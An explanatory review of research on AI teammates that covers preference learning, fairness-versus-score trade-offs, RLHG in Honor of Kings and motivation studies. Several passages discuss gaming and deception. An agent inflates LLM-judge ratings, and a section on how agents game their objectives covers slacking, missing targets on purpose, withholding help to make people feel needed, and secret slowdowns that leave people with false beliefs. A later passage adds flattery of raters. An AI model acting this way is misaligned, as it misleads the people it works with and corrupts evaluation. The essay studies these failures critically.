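Its developers checked several judges against human ratings, using five types of simulated player in five household tasks. The correlations ranged from 0.28, for a small model judging helpfulness, to 0.87, for GPT-5.2 judging empathy. DeepSeek-V3.1, the judge in the main experiments, had correlations of 0.74 to 0.77 on the three qualities. If the check used one game for each combination of player type and task, 25 in total, the true value behind a correlation of 0.75 could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

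Both players in those games were programs, so the human ratings came from onlookers. A judge that agrees with onlookers may still fail to measure how it feels to stand idle while an agent does all the work. The three qualities also don't match the objectives here very well. Trustfulness covers following the person's instructions and keeping them informed, which is relevant to directing and predicting a partner, but none of the three covers having a fair share of the work or making a contribution that matters.

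Another problem is that an agent trained with a judge can learn to get high ratings from it without becoming a better partner. The agent in *CollabBench* earned part of its reward from a language model that rated its helpfulness, trustfulness and empathy. The researchers then evaluated it on the same qualities with a language model, and its ratings rose by 24.4%. The study with 15 people is therefore important evidence, and they too rated this agent higher on all three qualities than a version trained only for efficiency. The researchers still think human checks are essential for qualities such as empathy.

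### Changing the division of work but not the score

The separate-kitchens experiment would vary predictability while the score stayed the same. An experimenter could do the same for workload fairness with a machine that takes four ingredients from a shelf every 40 seconds to make a soup. A four-minute round would then produce six soups as long as the shelf is full each time. If carrying an ingredient takes five seconds, one player could easily fill the shelf alone.

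The person plays with three versions of an agent, which carry one, two or three of the four ingredients and leave the rest to the person. If the person does their part, the team serves six soups with each version. The agent never does more than its share, so the team would serve nothing without the person, and the person's contribution is therefore the same with all three versions. To keep everything else constant, the agent should walk at the same speed on its own side of the room, and the person should be free to choose which ingredients to carry. The screen should show only the team's score, and everyone should get the same pay.

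People who want to do as little as possible should choose the agent that carries three of the four ingredients, people who like to be busy should choose the one that carries one, and people who want an equal share should choose the one that carries two. But someone might also choose that last agent because they find two ingredients a comfortable amount of work. Repeating the experiment with six ingredients would separate these motives, since a person who wants equality should then want to carry three.

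Participants should try all three versions in random order, then choose one for a longer final round, and only then answer questions. One question should be about who did more of the work, to check that participants noticed the difference.

The experimenters should also check that the scores were the same. A non-significant difference isn't enough to show this. They could decide in advance that a difference of a quarter of a soup is too small to matter, then show that the plausible range for the difference falls within that limit. They would also need enough people to detect a preference. If 65% of people truly prefer one agent to another, about 85 people must compare the two for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is roughly three times as many as compared each pair of agents in the target game.

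## How can an agent learn what its human partner wants?

Researchers can give people a questionnaire after a game, but an agent needs to know what its partner wants while they are still playing. One solution is to let people choose the agent's settings, as McDonald and Gonzalez did. Another is to reward the agent for qualities that people like on average, as Siu and colleagues hope to do with their correlations. But people may not know which settings they want, and an average hides the differences between people. So researchers have also tried training agents with partners that have unusual tastes, inferring a person's tastes from their actions, and asking people to compare examples of teamwork.

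### A partner who cooks only tomato soup

In the tomato kitchen designed by Yu and colleagues, an agent trained with Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions to the soup of a partner who cooks with tomatoes, which ruins it. Onion soup and tomato soup both earn 20 points. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but fetching the tomatoes takes so long that onion soup is still the better choice.

The agent's practice partners had learned to maximise the score, so they all made onion soup, and adding an onion to a half-full pot was always a good move. More partners wouldn't help if they too learned from the score alone.

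Yu and colleagues instead gave some of the practice partners tastes of their own. Their method, hidden-utility self-play or HSP, works like this:

1. The engineers list events that a person might like or dislike, such as picking up a dish or putting a tomato in the pot.
2. The program draws a random weight for each event. For putting an onion in the pot, for example, the weight in this kitchen is −10, 0 or 10.
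3. A partner learns to maximise its hidden reward, which is the sum of these weights over everything that happens. It practises with a second agent that maximises the ordinary score.
4. The program repeats this until it has 36 partners, then keeps 18 that behave differently from one another.
5. It adds 18 partners trained on the score, including early versions that still play badly.
6. The final agent practises with partners drawn at random from this pool. It doesn't see their weights, so it has to work out from their moves how to play with them.

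A partner that gets −10 for each onion it puts in the pot and 10 for each tomato will tend to make tomato soup, however far it has to walk. Many other sets of weights lead to the same behaviour, so the program keeps only half the partners. It counts how often each partner causes each event, starts with one partner, and repeatedly adds the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen. Without this step, the final agent's average score with a program that imitates human play fell from 107 to 84 in Counter Circuit.

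### What the agent learned from them

Yu and colleagues first tested HSP with scripted partners that were not in its practice pool. One of them only put tomatoes in the pot. The HSP agent averaged 278 points with it, while three agents whose practice partners had all been trained to maximize the score averaged between 16 and 23.

The researchers then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each of five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely with four agents and ranked them by how much they helped, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. They ranked HSP first in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where they preferred MEP.

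In the tomato kitchen, the HSP agent added 1.41 correct ingredients and 0.21 wrong ones per game to pots that were already partly full. The other agents never added a correct one, and added about 0.4 wrong ones. Adapting to tomato cooks didn't noticeably hurt teams whose human player preferred onions, which scored 340 points with HSP and between 325 and 344 with the other agents.

These results show that an agent can learn to work with an unusual preference it was never told about. But the final agent still maximises the score. It helps with tomato soup because a finished tomato soup earns points and a mixed one doesn't. If the person just enjoys serving, the agent has no reason to leave the serving to them unless doing so also produces more soup.

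In earlier trials, people felt uncomfortable when the agent was much faster than they were and left them little to contribute, so the researchers made it pause for seven steps before every move. Its training would never have taught it to do this, because pausing lowers the score that the agent learns to maximise.

The choice of events also limits which preferences the practice partners can have. The weight for delivering a soup was always −10 or 0, so some partners avoided deliveries but none got extra reward for making them. This kind of reward can't represent a dislike of unequal work, because each event has the same weight throughout the game. Whether one more delivery by the agent makes the division of work more or less equal depends on how many each player has already made.

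In Counter Circuit, the volunteers passed more onions across the counter with HSP than with the other agents. But the HSP agent in *Who is Helping Whom?* ignored every onion that a scripted cook offered it in the same kitchen. The two research groups may have trained or run the agent differently, but practice with varied hidden rewards evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will accept help. The approach hasn't become standard either. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* still relies on self-play partners that differ in style and skill.

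### Learning during the task

HSP does all its training before it meets the person, and it never produces an explicit estimate of what they like. Zhao, Simmons and Admoni, in *Learning Human Contribution Preferences in Collaborative Human-Robot Tasks* (2023), designed a robot that makes such an estimate and revises it after each of the person's actions. The team's total reward has three parts:

R = R_task + R_robot + R_human

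R_task is for getting the job done. R_robot reflects which actions suit the robot, so it is low for an object the robot might drop. R_human reflects which actions the person likes to do themselves. The person knows all three parts, but the robot doesn't know R_human.

The robot starts with a list of hypotheses about what the person wants (R_human) and a probability for each. When the person acts, the robot calculates how good that action would be under each hypothesis if the robot responded as well as possible. It assumes that people usually choose the best action, so a hypothesis becomes more probable if the person's action is the best one available under it.

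Suppose a person and a robot are loading one cup and three bowls into a dishwasher, an example adapted from Zhao and colleagues. The team gets 1 point per object. The robot gets 7 points for handling the cup and 4 for handling a bowl. The person gets 10 for their favourite kind of object and 4 for the other, but the robot doesn't know which kind they prefer. These are the totals for the first two objects when each teammate handles one.

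| | Person takes the cup, robot takes a bowl | Person takes a bowl, robot takes the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers the cup | 10 + 4 + 2 = **16** | 4 + 7 + 2 = 13 |
| Person prefers bowls | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | 10 + 7 + 2 = **19** |

The robot begins by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%, and the person takes the cup. That is the best choice if they prefer the cup, but not if they prefer bowls. The program gives an action 0.9 under a hypothesis that makes it the best choice and 0.1 under any other, and uses these values as exponents:

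P(prefers the cup) = 0.5e^0.9 / (0.5e^0.9 + 0.5e^0.1) ≈ 0.69

If the person makes the same choice the next time they load the dishwasher, the probability rises to 83%, and to 92% after a third time.

This update is cruder than the paper's general formula, which uses the totals themselves. With the same settings, that formula would make the robot more than 99% sure after one choice. Zhao and colleagues simplified the formula so that the robot learns nothing from an action that is best under both hypotheses, even if one hypothesis gives it a much higher total. The simpler update also recovers more easily when someone picks up the wrong thing by accident.

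### Leaving the person a choice

Now suppose the robot reaches for the cup first. Only bowls are left, so the person takes a bowl whatever they prefer. Taking a bowl is the best available action under both hypotheses, so the robot's estimate stays at 50%.

A robot that considers only the expected reward will tend to make this mistake. With the probabilities at 50%, it values either kind of object at an average of 7 for the person. Since the robot gets 3 more for the cup than for a bowl, it takes the cup. If the person prefers the cup, the team ends up with 23 points for all four objects instead of a possible 26. If the person prefers bowls, the total is 35 whether the robot takes the cup now or on its next turn.

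Zhao and colleagues therefore tested a version of the robot that gets a bonus for moves that let the person reveal a preference. The bonus depends on how much the person's next action could reduce the robot's uncertainty, measured by entropy. If the robot takes a bowl, the person can choose between the cup and a bowl. Either choice moves the probabilities to 69% and 31%, which reduces the entropy from 0.69 to 0.62. If the robot takes the cup, the entropy doesn't change. A large enough bonus makes the robot take a bowl first. The robot looks only one step ahead for such opportunities.

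### Simulated people and five real ones

Most of the evidence for this method comes from simulations. In 100 versions of a tidying task, each robot did best with simulated people who made decisions the way it assumed. The robots described above assumed people would rely on them to respond well, but they also worked well with people who made no assumption about what the robot would do. A rival robot that assumed people would teach it through their choices did better with simulated people who taught this way.

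The bonus for learning made no significant difference in the tidying task. It helped more in a spaceship game where one player acts as bait and the other shoots. Once the robot becomes the bait, the person has to shoot, even if they would rather be the bait. The robot with the bonus sometimes waited a turn to see which role the person took.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which five people each tidied up with four robots. In the last round, teams earned 86% of the best possible reward with the robot that sought information, 72% with the version that didn't, and 62% and 48% with two rival methods. People rated the first two robots as more fluent partners. The researchers did no statistical tests because they had so few participants. To calculate the best possible reward, they needed to know how much each person valued each object, so they presumably assigned those values. If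 so, the pilot tested whether a robot could infer an assigned preference, which people may express more consistently than a real one.

The method also makes strong assumptions. In the simulations, the robot already knew the possible reward values and only had to work out which object each belonged to. The person's preferences stayed the same and concerned only their own actions, so this version of R_human can't represent a preference about what the robot does, such as wanting it to do its share or stay away from the glasses.

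### Asking people to compare

A person can also express a preference about what *both* teammates do by comparing two examples of teamwork. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a cooperation game in which both players have the same reward but only the person knows it. The reward covers both the task's goal and how the person wants the team to reach it, so the agent has to learn both from the person's comparisons.

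The agent records its play with the person, picks two short clips and asks which one the person prefers. It then fits a reward function using the Bradley-Terry model, with each clip's utility equal to the sum of the estimated rewards for its steps. It practises with this reward, records new clips and asks again.

Two other quantities affect how hard this is. *Human flexibility* is the number of strategies the person is willing to follow, so somebody who will only fetch onions has just one. *Access* is the share of training in which the agent can learn from the person's actual actions. Without access, the agent in these experiments had to imagine a partner who moved at random.

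Bhambri and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving and on simulated bodies in which each player controlled some of the joints. The agent did best with a partner who had one strategy and gave it complete access. It did worse when the partner switched among three strategies, because it had to learn a response to each one, and much worse without access.

In these experiments, a program rather than a person compared the clips, and it always preferred the one with the higher reward. The agents could ask for up to 800 comparisons in the driving task and 1,400 in the tasks with bodies. If a person took ten seconds for each, 1,400 comparisons would take nearly four hours. Having a person play with the agent throughout training would take even longer. One task had a million training steps, so at ten steps a second the person would have to play for about 28 hours.

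The 2023 paper also includes a study with 20 people, but it didn't test the comparisons. People made soup with a helper, either choosing their own actions or following a plan. Everyone who followed the plan finished. When people had to choose, only 6 of the 20 took the bowl the helper passed them, and only 2 of those 6 finished. People also found choosing somewhat more demanding and frustrating. However, the screen highlighted the plan's next step in red, so the plan removed most of the thinking as well as the need to adapt. The study doesn't establish that people want to work with a rigid plan or answer hundreds of questions to get one.

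### Why did the person leave the onions alone?

Suppose an agent fills every pot with onions while the person fetches dishes and serves. The person may dislike handling onions. They may have no preference and be letting the agent keep the job it seems to have chosen. Or they may want to add onions but find that the agent always gets there first. The agent should keep adding onions in the first case and let the person add some in the third, but it sees the same behaviour in both.

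To learn more about what its partner wants, an agent has to change what it does, because watching more of the same games won't identify the partner's reward. Yu and colleagues prove that any fixed way of playing fits some hidden reward, and their proof allows infinitely many rewards that fit it equally well. The table shows how each kind of person would probably respond to a change.

| What the agent does | Dislikes onions | Defers to the agent | Was crowded out |
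|---|---|---|---|
| Fills every pot | Serves | Serves | Serves |
| Takes over the serving | Avoids the onions or adds them slowly | Adds onions | Adds onions |
| Waits, leaving both jobs open | Serves | Waits, or takes either job | Adds onions |

Hidden-reward training doesn't solve this problem, because the HSP agent only learns which response to a partner's moves earns the most points. If it earns the most by filling the pots itself, it will do that with all three people.

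Zhao and colleagues' method can distinguish a person who dislikes a task from one whom the robot has crowded out of it. The robot doesn't count an action as evidence if the person had no alternative, and the bonus for learning encourages it to give them one. The method can also recognise deference when the robot is known to be much better suited to a task, such as handling onions. Leaving the onions to the robot is then best for the team whatever the person prefers, so the robot learns nothing about their preference from that choice. But a person who holds back out of politeness or habit will look like someone who dislikes onions.

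Comparisons could in principle distinguish all three people. The agent would show two clips with equal scores, one in which the person adds the onions and the agent serves, and one in which they swap jobs. Someone who dislikes onions should choose the second clip, and someone who was crowded out should choose the first. Someone who was deferring should have no consistent preference when the agent repeats the question with different clips.

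The agent needs suitable clips to do this. If it has always filled the pots itself, its recordings won't include the alternative. The clips must also have equal scores, or the person may choose the one with more soup. Bhambri and colleagues didn't test such a comparison, and their simulated people responded only to the reward the program gave them.

It may be easier for the agent to ask people directly, as Gombolay and colleagues' robot did when it asked whether they preferred fetching or building. This takes one question instead of hundreds, but it only works if the engineer already knows which preference matters.

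### When the person adapts too

People probably often defer to an agent, because they adjust to it while it adjusts to them. The practice partners in HSP learned their habits in advance and don't change them in response to the final agent. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier methods, including HSP, neglect this mutual adaptation.

Researchers used a version of Overcooked with three recipes, each of which needs an ingredient from both players. They first trained a set of followers with partners that each stuck to one recipe, so the followers learned to wait and see which recipe their partner was making. They then stopped training the followers and had the final agent practise with them.

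This agent completed 82% of its games with followers it hadn't met before. The same design completed 63% when it had practised only with the partners that stuck to one recipe. In a study with 25 people, teams completed 79.6% of their games with the new agent and 52.0% with the strongest rival (p = 0.024). People also rated the new agent as more adaptive. The researchers didn't compare it with HSP, so the study doesn't show which method copes better with unusual tastes.

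The agent succeeded with followers partly by taking the lead. It chose a recipe first in about 80% of games, and when it did, the follower made the same recipe 84% of the time. This solves the coordination problem but can hide what the follower wants. If a person makes a tomato and carrot salad because the agent has already started one, the agent can't tell whether they would rather have made something else. Biswas and colleagues leave partners with hidden goals to future work.

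In another version, each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the agent learned to test them by holding up one ingredient and watching how they reacted. When the ingredient didn't suit the partner, the agent switched to one that did in 61% of games, but only 21% of the games in which it switched ended in success. An agent could test for preferences the same way, by picking up an onion and waiting to see whether the person seems to want the job. But this agent learned to test its partners because it lost points when it chose a recipe they couldn't make. It would have no such reason to find out which job a person enjoys if the team scores the same either way.

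## How should an agent weigh these objectives against the score?

An agent rewarded only for the total score has no reason to leave soups for a partner who likes serving them, even if it has detected that preference. To change this, a designer has to include the partner's preferences in the agent's objective and decide what the agent should do when they conflict with the score.

### Three ways to combine objectives

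Let S be the team's score and E a measure of the person's experience, such as how evenly the work is divided. Designers can combine them in three main ways.

- **A weighted sum.** The agent maximises S + αE. The designer has to choose α, the number of points that one unit of experience is worth.
- **A minimum score.** The agent maximises E but must keep S above a floor. The designer has to choose the floor, and treats any points above it as worth nothing in themselves.
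- **A Pareto set.** A program finds every option in which neither S nor E can improve without loss to the other, and somebody picks one. The designer has to choose which objectives to include and who does the picking.

All three also need a good measure of E, which may be the hardest part.

The Overcooked example shows how the methods differ. Convention A produced 10 soups with a gap of 8 between the players' contributions, and convention B produced 9 soups with a gap of 1. Suppose there are two more conventions, with these averages.

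| Convention | Soups | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 9.5 | 6 |
| D | 8 | 4 |

D has fewer soups than B and a larger gap, so nobody who wants soup and equality should choose it. The other three form the Pareto set.

A weighted sum never selects C. If each unit of the gap costs the person w soups, A is best when w is below 1/7 and B is best when w is above it. At exactly 1/7, A and B are each worth 8.86 soups and C is worth 8.64. An agent with a minimum score of 9.5 would choose C, however, because it has a smaller gap than A. (If only long-run averages mattered, the team could beat C by alternating between A and B, for an average of 9.5 soups and a gap of 4.5. Someone who can't stand a gap of 8 would then have a bad game every other time.)

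A small increase in the minimum score can make the gap much larger. For example, raising the minimum from 9 soups to 9.5 moves the agent from B to C, which increases the gap from 1 to 6. A designer who has seen the whole Pareto set would notice this, but one who picks a minimum because it sounds reasonable might not.

People often seem to want an agent to keep the score above some minimum while considering their other preferences. Chang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people want a robot to consider which tasks they like as long as the team's efficiency doesn't suffer too much, but they admit that nobody knows how much is too much. For their cookie robot, they used a weighted sum instead of a minimum, with weights of 0.7 for output and 0.3 for equity. These weights are hard to interpret on their own because the researchers first rescaled inequity so that the smallest and largest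 values in their earlier data became 0 and 1. If that data had included a more unfair division, the same weight of 0.3 would have penalised a given inequity less.

Sometimes a designer can choose an agent that people like more without lowering the score. In the target game of Mayer and colleagues, teams with the Omit agent scored about the same as teams with the Ignorant agent, but most people liked Omit more. A designer should look for agents like Omit before giving up any points.

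### When the agent doesn't know the weight

An agent that has just met its partner doesn't know their w. Suppose it thinks w is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5.

| Convention | Value if w = 0 | Value if w = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 8.5 | 8.75 |

The agent should choose B, even though half of the people it might be playing with would prefer A. Choosing B leaves someone who doesn't mind the gap one soup worse off, while choosing A leaves someone who does mind it 2.5 worse off. B is the better choice as long as the probability that w is 0.5 exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

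An agent that knew the weight w in advance would average 9.25, because it could give each person their preferred convention. Learning w by any of the methods discussed earlier is therefore worth up to half a soup per game. The loss from asking a quick question before the first game would probably be smaller.

This calculation assumes that only the person's satisfaction matters. If the soups are for customers, the score matters to them too, and the designer might set a minimum score to protect them.

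### Rewarding improvement over a baseline

Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain (RLHG) is the most developed attempt to train a partner on human experience as well as the score. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with an example in which a person and an agent are on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can move. The agent can push the obstacle aside and take a coin, or pull it back so that the person can take the coin. The team earns one point either way, but the person gets to do something only in the second case.

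The researchers applied RLHG to Honor of Kings, an online game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. They asked 30 experienced players to vote for up to five goals. The most popular was a high MVP score, a rating of how well an individual player did, which got more votes than winning. Players also wanted to join in team fights, have highlights such as killing two enemies in quick succession, and collect resources. Everything except winning became part of a "human reward", which the agent learned to increase in several steps:

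1. An existing agent called Wukong, trained to win, plays alongside a program that imitates human players. A neural network learns to predict how much human reward the simulated person will earn from each point in the game. This prediction is the baseline.
2. A copy of Wukong continues training with the same simulated person. The gain from an action is the human reward that follows it minus the baseline.
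3. Another network estimates the average gain from actions that help, which are those with a gain above zero.
4. The training encourages or discourages each action according to

A + α(Δ − Δ̂)

Here A is how much better the action is than expected for the agent's original task, Δ is the gain, Δ̂ is the average gain from helpful actions in that situation, and α is the weight on the person's goals, which the researchers set to 2.

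Suppose the simulated person would normally go on to earn 5 units of human reward, but earns 7 because the agent leaves a monster for them to kill, a gain of 2. If helpful actions in that situation usually gain 1.5, leaving the monster gets 2 × (2 − 1.5) = 1 unit of encouragement, in addition to its effect on the task. If the person would have earned 5 whatever the agent did, the gain is 0 and the action gets 2 × (0 − 1.5) = −3.

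Half of the training games had only agents on the team, so that the agent wouldn't forget how to win.

Gao and colleagues compared this agent with one that added the human reward to its own, without the baseline. In simulated games, the simpler agent followed its partner around all game and won far less often. The RLHG agent won only slightly less often than Wukong. The researchers think the simpler agent went wrong because it got credit for things the person had achieved alone.

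That explanation is incomplete, because subtracting a fixed baseline doesn't change which behaviour is best. Getting the person to 7 is better than getting them to 6, whether the agent's reward is the total or the improvement over 5. With the type of training that Gao and colleagues used, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's current action leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, and neither of the amounts that RLHG subtracts depends on that action. The two agents therefore have the same objective in theory. The baseline may have helped by making learning steadier, but it wouldn't stop an agent from following people around if that were the best way to earn the combined reward.

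The choice of α limits the loss more directly. Gao and colleagues trained agents with different values of α and found that those with higher values helped the simulated person more but won fewer games. When α was too high, the team lost so often that even the person's MVP score fell. They chose 2 because it helped the person a lot and reduced wins only slightly. In effect, they explored some of the possible trade-offs and then used their judgment to set a minimum score.

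They also tested a switch that makes the agent help the person only when the team's prospects look good enough. Raising the threshold led to more wins and less help. This is a sensible way to protect the score, since giving somebody a highlight is less risky when the team is comfortably ahead.

### What the players gained and gave up

The 30 players, half ranked in the top 1% and the rest in the top 30%, then tested the agents. Each played 20 matches with either four Wukong agents or four RLHG agents as teammates, without knowing which. They earned $5 per match, plus $2 for a win. These are the averages, with ratings out of 5.

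| | Top 1%, Wukong | Top 1%, RLHG | Top 30%, Wukong | Top 30%, RLHG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Share of team fights joined | 46% | 58% | 41% | 59% |
| Resources collected | 5.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Gaming experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
| Overall preference | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

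With RLHG teammates, the weaker players did better on all four personal goals than the stronger players did with Wukong. Both groups clearly preferred RLHG. One player complained that the Wukong agents left them "feeling isolated and undervalued".

Gao and colleagues conclude that the better experience outweighed the lower win rate. But the published percentages suggest that each player had about ten matches with each type of agent, so players won roughly half a match less with RLHG on average, a difference they could hardly have noticed. The ratings show that people liked the help, but not that they would knowingly give up wins for it. The size of the loss is also uncertain. If we treat the matches as independent, the true effect could be between 3 percentage points more wins and 13 fewer, though the simulated games suggest that a small loss is real.

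The instructions may have widened the difference in ratings, because they told players that their teammates would help them achieve their individual goals, and Wukong was trained only to win. RLHG had also trained with a simulated human, while Wukong had trained only with other agents, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from the new objective. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained with the simulated human but only to win.

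Each team also had only one person, so four machines could give up monsters for that person. Two people on the same team might want the same monster, and Gao and colleagues leave helping several people at once to future work.

### How an agent can game these objectives

An agent trained on a measure may learn to raise it in ways the designer didn't intend. For example, an agent trained only to equalise the players' contributions can do so by working less. In convention A the person serves one soup, so the agent could also serve one and then stop, which would make the gap 0 but leave the team with 2 soups.

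Including the score in a weighted sum prevents this in most cases. Two soups with no gap are worth 2, while convention B is worth 9 − w, so stopping early is better only if w is above 7. Less obvious kinds of slacking are harder to prevent. In the target game, the gap between the two players' scores helped predict which agent people chose, so a designer might use it as a reward. An agent could then keep the scores equal by missing a few targets whenever it was ahead. People may well notice this, since most of those who compared the Delay agent with Omit preferred the one that didn't pause.

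Measures of effort have the opposite problem, because an agent can reduce the person's workload by taking over the task. In *What Can I Do for You* (2026), players found a virtual-reality game less demanding when an AI companion played it for them, but their ratings for challenge, mastery and meaning dropped sharply. They described the experience as watching rather than playing.

An agent can also make a person feel useful by leaving them trivial work. Rewarding the agent for the person's deliveries would encourage this, because deliveries can rise without changing the team's score, as they did in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment. Comparing the team's score with what it would be if the person did nothing seems safer, but an agent can game that too.

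| What the agent does | Soups with the person's help | Soups if the person does nothing | Apparent contribution | Improvement on what the agent could do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks at one pot while the person uses another | 11 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Leaves the serving to the person, but takes over if they stop | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the serving to the person and never takes over | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

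In the last case, the person seems indispensable only because the agent won't carry a bowl to the counter. Measuring the person's contribution against the agent's best solo performance removes the agent's incentive to hold back.

This standard is hard to meet, though. If the agent can serve 9 soups alone in our original example, the person in convention B serves 4 soups without raising the team's total. That is no reason to reject B if the person just wants to share the work. But a designer who also wants the person to make a difference would have to give them a task they can do better than the agent.

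RLHG has a similar limitation. Players earned higher MVP scores, the game's own rating of their value, but their teams didn't win more often. The agent had learned to help people achieve their personal goals, as Gao and colleagues intended, but there is no sign in the results that it helped them contribute more to winning.

### Does it matter if the person knows?

Many people happily play games on an easy setting. If someone asks the agent to slow down so that they can keep up, it helps them by doing so. But if the agent slows down secretly and the person thinks they have become as good as it is, their satisfaction depends on a false belief.

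Telling people about the help doesn't necessarily spoil it. The University of Saskatchewan's *Aim assist in the crosshairs* describes how Regan Mandryk and her colleagues tested aim assistance, which helps weaker players hit their targets. They found no negative effects from knowing that some players had it. The RLHG players also knew their teammates were supposed to help them, and still enjoyed the help.

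Neither example involves an agent that pretends to need someone, but a person who serves 9 soups may feel foolish on learning that the agent could have served them all. Designers could test for this by telling people exactly what the agent does and then letting them choose between it and an ordinary partner. For RLHG, the explanation would have to include the lost wins. If people still choose the helpful agent, its designer has a good defence against the charge of manipulation. If they change their minds, their earlier ratings depended partly on not knowing what the agent was doing.

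Disclosure doesn't turn trivial work into a real contribution, but it does let the person decide whether they mind.

### Should the agent aim for high ratings?

The simplest way to make an agent care about people's experience might be to train it to get high ratings. The best argument for this is that the people on the team have a better claim than the designer to decide what good teamwork is. The score reflects somebody's preferences too, and the Honor of Kings players gave more votes to their own MVP scores than to winning. Sheng and Paleja acknowledge that an agent like theirs could pursue the task reward at the expense of what users want, and recommend evaluating such agents with human preference data before using them in the real world.

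People also say they want things that no task score would include. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents who worried that automating a task would make it less fulfilling wanted the AI to do less of it. Many were willing to let the AI do much of the work as long as they stayed involved or had the final say.

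However, people aren't very good at describing their preferences to an AI. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared instructions people wrote for an AI with choices they made. Two choices predicted a person's preferences as well as their written instructions did. People also misjudged which method worked better and often picked the less accurate one. To respect people's wishes, a designer should probably observe their choices as well as ask what they want.

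A more serious weakness of ratings is that people can like something that is bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions that users of the chatbot Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. An AI classifier flagged those that could leave a user with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. For example, some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word.

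Users gave the flagged interactions a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had actually judged or acted against their own values. But ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. If a kitchen agent secretly arranged for people to feel indispensable, they might also rate it highly because they hadn't noticed.

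This evidence is limited because we don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer, and some may sincerely want to defer to an AI. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to elicit harmful ones did not substantially change the share of harmful answers. The results therefore show that ratings can miss a harm, but not that training on ratings necessarily makes it worse.

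Another approach is to reward the agent for increasing what the person can do, which researchers call empowerment. *AvE* (2020) describes an agent that clears a path so people can reach their goal themselves. The agent doesn't need to know what the goal is. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a programming assistant, training it to write only the predictable part of a program and stop when the programmer has a decision to make.

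They find the stopping point by multiplying the probabilities that a language model gives to each successive piece of text, and stopping before the product falls below a threshold. If the first three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the product is 0.77. If the fourth has a probability of 0.3, the product falls to 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would learn to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

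In a test with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them more often and deleted less of what they accepted. They may have preferred it as much for its accuracy as for leaving decisions to them.

Pursuing empowerment can also go wrong. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when reaching that goal closes off other options. For instance, putting onions in a pot rules out tomato soup, so an agent trying to preserve the person's choices might keep the pot empty. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines how helping one person can reduce what a bystander can do.

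Ellis and colleagues trained their assistant without human ratings and asked for people's preferences only after it was finished. This is probably the best way to use ratings for an AI teammate too. An agent that has never trained on ratings can't have learned to flatter the people who give them, so a high rating is better evidence that it is a good partner.

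## Do the findings hold outside short, low-stakes games?

The findings probably hold in part. People at work also care about control, predictability and feeling that a result is their own. But researchers seldom measure these preferences and output in the same study, and many of the workplace experiments are as short as the games.

The games leave out several things that could change what a person wants from a partner:

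- **Long acquaintance.** Even the Honor of Kings players had only about ten matches with each type of agent. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig and colleagues distinguish how closely a person and an AI work together on one task from how regularly they do so over time. They expect the larger effects on people's thinking and on team dynamics when both are high. A game of Overcooked is high on closeness and has almost no history.
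- **Skill.** Nobody needs to be good at virtual soup next year, but a worker who leaves the hard parts to an agent may get worse at the job.
- **Wages.** Some players earned more for a higher score, as in the larger Hanabi study, but a few dollars are not a salary or a promotion.
- **Responsibility for errors.** No player has to explain a burnt soup to a manager.
- **Other people.** Nobody eats the soup.

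These omissions bias the results in different directions. Wages and customers give people more reason to care about the score, while responsibility gives them more reason to want a partner they can understand and overrule, even if they don't enjoy overruling it.

### Better work, then less motivation

In four experiments published in *Scientific Reports*, more than 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing an email, a Facebook post or a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for their first task and then did a second one alone. In their own summary, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*, the researchers compare this group with people who had no AI.

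ChatGPT improved the assisted work. For example, the performance reviews were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when people moved on to the unaided task, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11% across the experiments, and their boredom rose by an average of 20%. People who had worked without AI stayed about the same. These percentages don't show how large the changes were compared with the ordinary differences between people.

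The researchers think AI takes over the demanding parts of a task, which are often the interesting ones. They also found that people felt less in control while using AI and regained that feeling when they worked alone, but their motivation fell. If losing control had caused that drop, we might expect motivation to recover too. A simpler explanation is that writing an email alone feels tedious just after a machine has helped with a similar job. People who miss a good partner would give the same answers, so the drop doesn't show that they disliked working with the AI.

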